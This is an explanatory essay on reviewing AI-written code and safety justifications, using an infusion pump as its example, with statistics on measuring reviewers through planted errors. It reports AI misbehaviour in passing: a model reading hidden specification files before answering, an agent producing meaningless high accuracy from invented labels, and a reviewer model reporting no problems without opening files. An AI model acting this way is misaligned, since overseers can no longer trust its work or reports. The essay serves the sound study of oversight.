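*For every clock hour h, the doses delivered during h total at most 10 mg.*

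The program satisfies this, so the checker accepts the proof. The safety case still has the same gap, though the evidence on one side of it is now much more impressive.

The wrong proof still guarantees that the pump never delivers more than 20 mg in any 60 minutes. A proof of a 5 mg limit per clock hour would guarantee the required limit of 10 mg in any 60 minutes. However, the pump would then refuse any single dose above 5 mg, which could leave some patients in pain.

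A specification is much shorter than a program, so it is easier for someone outside the software team to check. Before work on the proof starts, the clinical team could decide what the pump should do with particular requests, including 9 mg at 10:59 and 9 mg at 11:01. The wrong specification permits both doses, so this example would expose it. The proof also assumes that the pump's clock is right and that its motor delivers the amount the program commands, and both assumptions need separate evidence.

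### Independence and labels

A reviewer's independence depends on what they have read as well as who employs them. For the pump, one of the programmer's colleagues who has read only the requirement may write more independent tests than an outside consultant who read the justification first.

The work therefore needs at least three people besides the author. A tester writes tests from the requirement and doesn't see the code until the tests are finished. A reviewer records a verdict on the code before reading the justification, then traces its sentences and looks for defeaters. Someone with clinical knowledge settles what "hourly" means and decides whether the team can accept the remaining doubts. The author answers questions but doesn't decide whether the answers are good enough.

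If a model writes the tests, the team has to make sure that it can't open the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Google's Gemini tool read the experiment's specification files from the disk before answering, so the author had to repeat the run with file access blocked. Smaller clues can also affect what a model catches. Amazon Q, one of the other reviewing models, caught the gas-day bug in all five runs when the code contained an unused date-related import, but in only two of five after the author removed the import.

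Having an agent check its own work is unreliable. In the main task of Ma and colleagues' study, participants used an agent to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so the agent usually invented that information from certain columns and then predicted it from the same columns, which gave high but meaningless accuracy. One participant had agents criticise each other, and another asked the agent to compare its work with the task's requirements. Both submitted complete work without catching the fault.

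Labels should show which text a model wrote, which model it was, what the model had seen and who changed the text afterwards. The label on a test might read: "Expected results written by model A from the dose requirement, without access to the program; checked by a clinical engineer." In the code review trials, disclosing AI use did little to make reviewers more careful, so teams shouldn't rely on labels as warnings. But labels do let a reviewer see at once whether the code and its tests came from the same session. And if somebody later finds that a model treats "hourly" as a clock hour, the team can search for everything else that model wrote about time limits.

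### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

To find out what the procedure catches, a team can plant known errors in a copy of the review material and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 14 of 20, the detection rate is 70% and the false acceptance rate is 30%. With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%.

The width of that interval matters for the safety case. In the earlier example, a false acceptance rate of 30% meant that 7.7% of accepted justifications were wrong. Across the interval, the share of wrong justifications could be from about 4% to nearly 13%.

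A perfect score also leaves room for doubt. If reviewers miss a share m of errors, their chance of finding all 20 is

(1 − m)²⁰

This probability is still about 5% when m is 14%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of planted errors, which gives an upper limit of 15% for the miss rate. To lower the limit to 1%, reviewers would have to find 300 out of 300 planted errors.

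These calculations assume that each planted error is an independent test. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found no mistakes among 178 claims by an AI code-review system, but declined to use the resulting upper limit of about 2% on the error rate, partly because the experiment had only eight cases and so the claims were not independent. Likewise, 20 errors planted in one file by one engineer are much weaker evidence than 20 planted in different files by different people.

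The number of real errors the reviewers find during the same exercise allows a rough estimate of how many are still hidden. If they find 7 real errors and their detection rate is 70%, the estimated total is

7 / 0.7 = 10

so 3 are still hidden. The interval for the detection rate alone would put the number of hidden errors anywhere between 1 and 8, and chance in which real errors the reviewers happened to find makes the true range wider.

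The formula also gives a misleading answer when reviewers find no real errors, because its estimate of hidden errors is then zero whatever their detection rate. The pump has one serious fault. Reviewers who detect 70% of such faults would miss it 30% of the time, and the estimate would then be zero even though the fault was still there.

The material should include sound items, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 changes that had none. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects. Checking the reasons for rejections is also important, because a reviewer who rejects the pump's code for its variable names hasn't found the clock-hour fault. In the pipeline test, a language model judged that 44 of the main reviewer's 46 rejections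 of defects named the planted defect. Most of the objections to the 69 other changes named real weaknesses, so they weren't all false alarms.

The team should decide beforehand how to count reviews that never finish. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small test in which an automated auditor detected 10 of 12 planted defects. The other two attempts returned no report because the model's provider had a capacity problem, and after further attempts the auditor had detected all 12. The team should use the lower figure if an item without a report would normally go through, and the higher figure if it would wait for another review.

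Planted errors must never reach a real product, so they belong in a separate copy, with a list that someone checks afterwards.

### Whether planted errors are as hard to find as real ones

The estimate of 3 hidden errors assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewers found 70% of the planted errors but only 35% of the real ones, the 7 real errors they found would be out of 20, leaving 13 hidden.

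Ma and colleagues' results show how much the choice of planted errors can affect the score. In the finished analysis, participants caught 28% of the defects that were apparent from the text, such as using only one measure of adoption, but 5% of those that required comparing a claim or chart with the evidence (both calculated from the published counts). A team that planted only the first kind would get a catch rate more than five times its reviewers' rate on the second.

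Errors in model-written work may differ from planted ones in the same way. Approval training and earlier reviews tend to remove obvious errors, whereas an engineer who plants an error quickly may well choose an obvious one. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that the small changes used in mutation testing don't resemble the faults that models make. Their evidence is indirect. They selected test suites for detecting mutants, and those suites triggered only about a third of the hard model-written faults. Even so, changing 10 to 11 in the pump's code would be a poor way to test whether reviewers can find a misread requirement.

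Errors that got past reviewers before are a better source. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, describe how they did this at Airbnb:

1. Collect security flaws that outside researchers, hired testers or the company's own engineers found and confirmed.
2. Keep those that somebody fixed by changing the code.
3. Restore the code as it was just before the fix, or find the change that first introduced the flaw.
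4. Give this to the reviewer without the report of the flaw.
5. Have a separate judge decide whether the reviewer's findings would have led a developer to fix it.

For the restored code, they also had a model confirm that the flaw was present before the fix and absent afterwards. They tested three models as reviewers on both kinds of material.

| Model | Found in the change that introduced the flaw (40 cases) | Found in the restored code (49 cases) |
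|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

GPT-5.5 did best on one task and Sonnet 4.6 on the other, although neither lead was statistically significant. The instructions and some of the flaws differed between the tasks. A team should therefore measure its reviewers on the kind of work they will do. GPT-5.5 judged all three models, including itself, so a person should check at least a sample of such verdicts.

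The pump's makers could take errors from complaints, recalls and faults found late in testing, and restore the version that reviewers had approved, with its original justification. The reviewers in the exercise must not have worked on those cases. The errors should be ones that reviewers missed. Eleven of the planted defects in the astrophysics test instead came from objections that the pipeline's reviewer had raised in earlier work, so it was already known to catch errors of that kind.

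Past misses have their own bias, because they include only the errors that somebody eventually found. Many will also have been made by people rather than models. To collect errors made by models, a team could have models write programs and justifications for requirements that already have a trusted solution. The team would then compare each program with that solution and keep the wrong programs that pass its usual tests. Hamidi and colleagues collected their faulty programs in much the same way, but without justifications.

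Bowkis and colleagues propose another exercise, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team tries to find them with help from agents. It would show which errors get past which kinds of review. But errors that an agent hides on purpose may be easier to find than the ones it makes by accident.

The best check on the assumption is to use planted and natural errors in the same study. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) uses both. An agent planted nine defects in each of 47 design documents, and a separate set of 11 older documents each contained one natural defect that a later change corrected. If reviewers find natural errors less often than planted ones, the team can use the lower rate.

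### Choosing what gets full review

A model can write justifications much faster than people can check them. Suppose a safety case has 300 claims and all eight steps together take four hours per claim. One reviewer would need 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, to check text that a model might produce in an afternoon. If the team rushes the whole review, the false acceptance rate will probably rise for every claim, including the most dangerous ones.

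A team can instead estimate how much harm an hour of review would prevent:

(chance the justification is wrong × detection rate × harm if the claim is false) / hours of review

Suppose the overdose justification has a 5% chance of being wrong, an error would cause 1,000 units of harm, and the review takes four hours. At a detection rate of 70%, each hour of review prevents 8.75 units of expected harm. A justification about the brightness of the screen might have a 20% chance of being wrong, but if an error would cause only 10 units of harm and the review takes one hour, that hour prevents 1.4 units at the same detection rate. Reviewers should therefore check the overdose claim first, even though its justification is less likely to be wrong. They should also give higher priority to claims with no independent support.

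Skipping small changes and using coverage to decide which tests deserve a closer look are both unreliable shortcuts. In Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's test, all 40 changes contained a confirmed flaw, but Opus 4.7 reported no problems in 12 of them without opening a single file. Those 12 were mostly small changes, such as a changed setting or a single altered line. Hamidi and colleagues found that choosing tests by coverage or mutation score was little better than choosing them at random for the same amount of effort.

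Quick checks can still remove some bad material before a person reviews it. For pull requests, Gong and colleagues recommend confirming that the change isn't empty, that the description isn't too short for the amount of code, and that it contains no leftover template text. They didn't test how much these checks would catch, and the coverage sentence would pass all three.

The team should also fully review a random sample of the claims it ranked low, because the ranking depends on guesses. If it samples 20 and finds no errors, the rule of three implies that reviewers would find errors in at most about 15% of the low-ranked claims. If reviewers detect 70% of the wrong claims, up to about 21% could be wrong. This bound is weak, but without the sample the team would have no measurement of those claims.

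If the team doesn't have time to review an important justification, it should leave the claim marked as unfinished. The team can also give reviewers less text to check. For the pump, it could delete the coverage sentence and cite the coverage report only as evidence that the tests executed both branches of the dose check. The reviewer would then have one fewer justification to check, and anyone reading the safety case could see that nothing yet supports the 60-minute limit.
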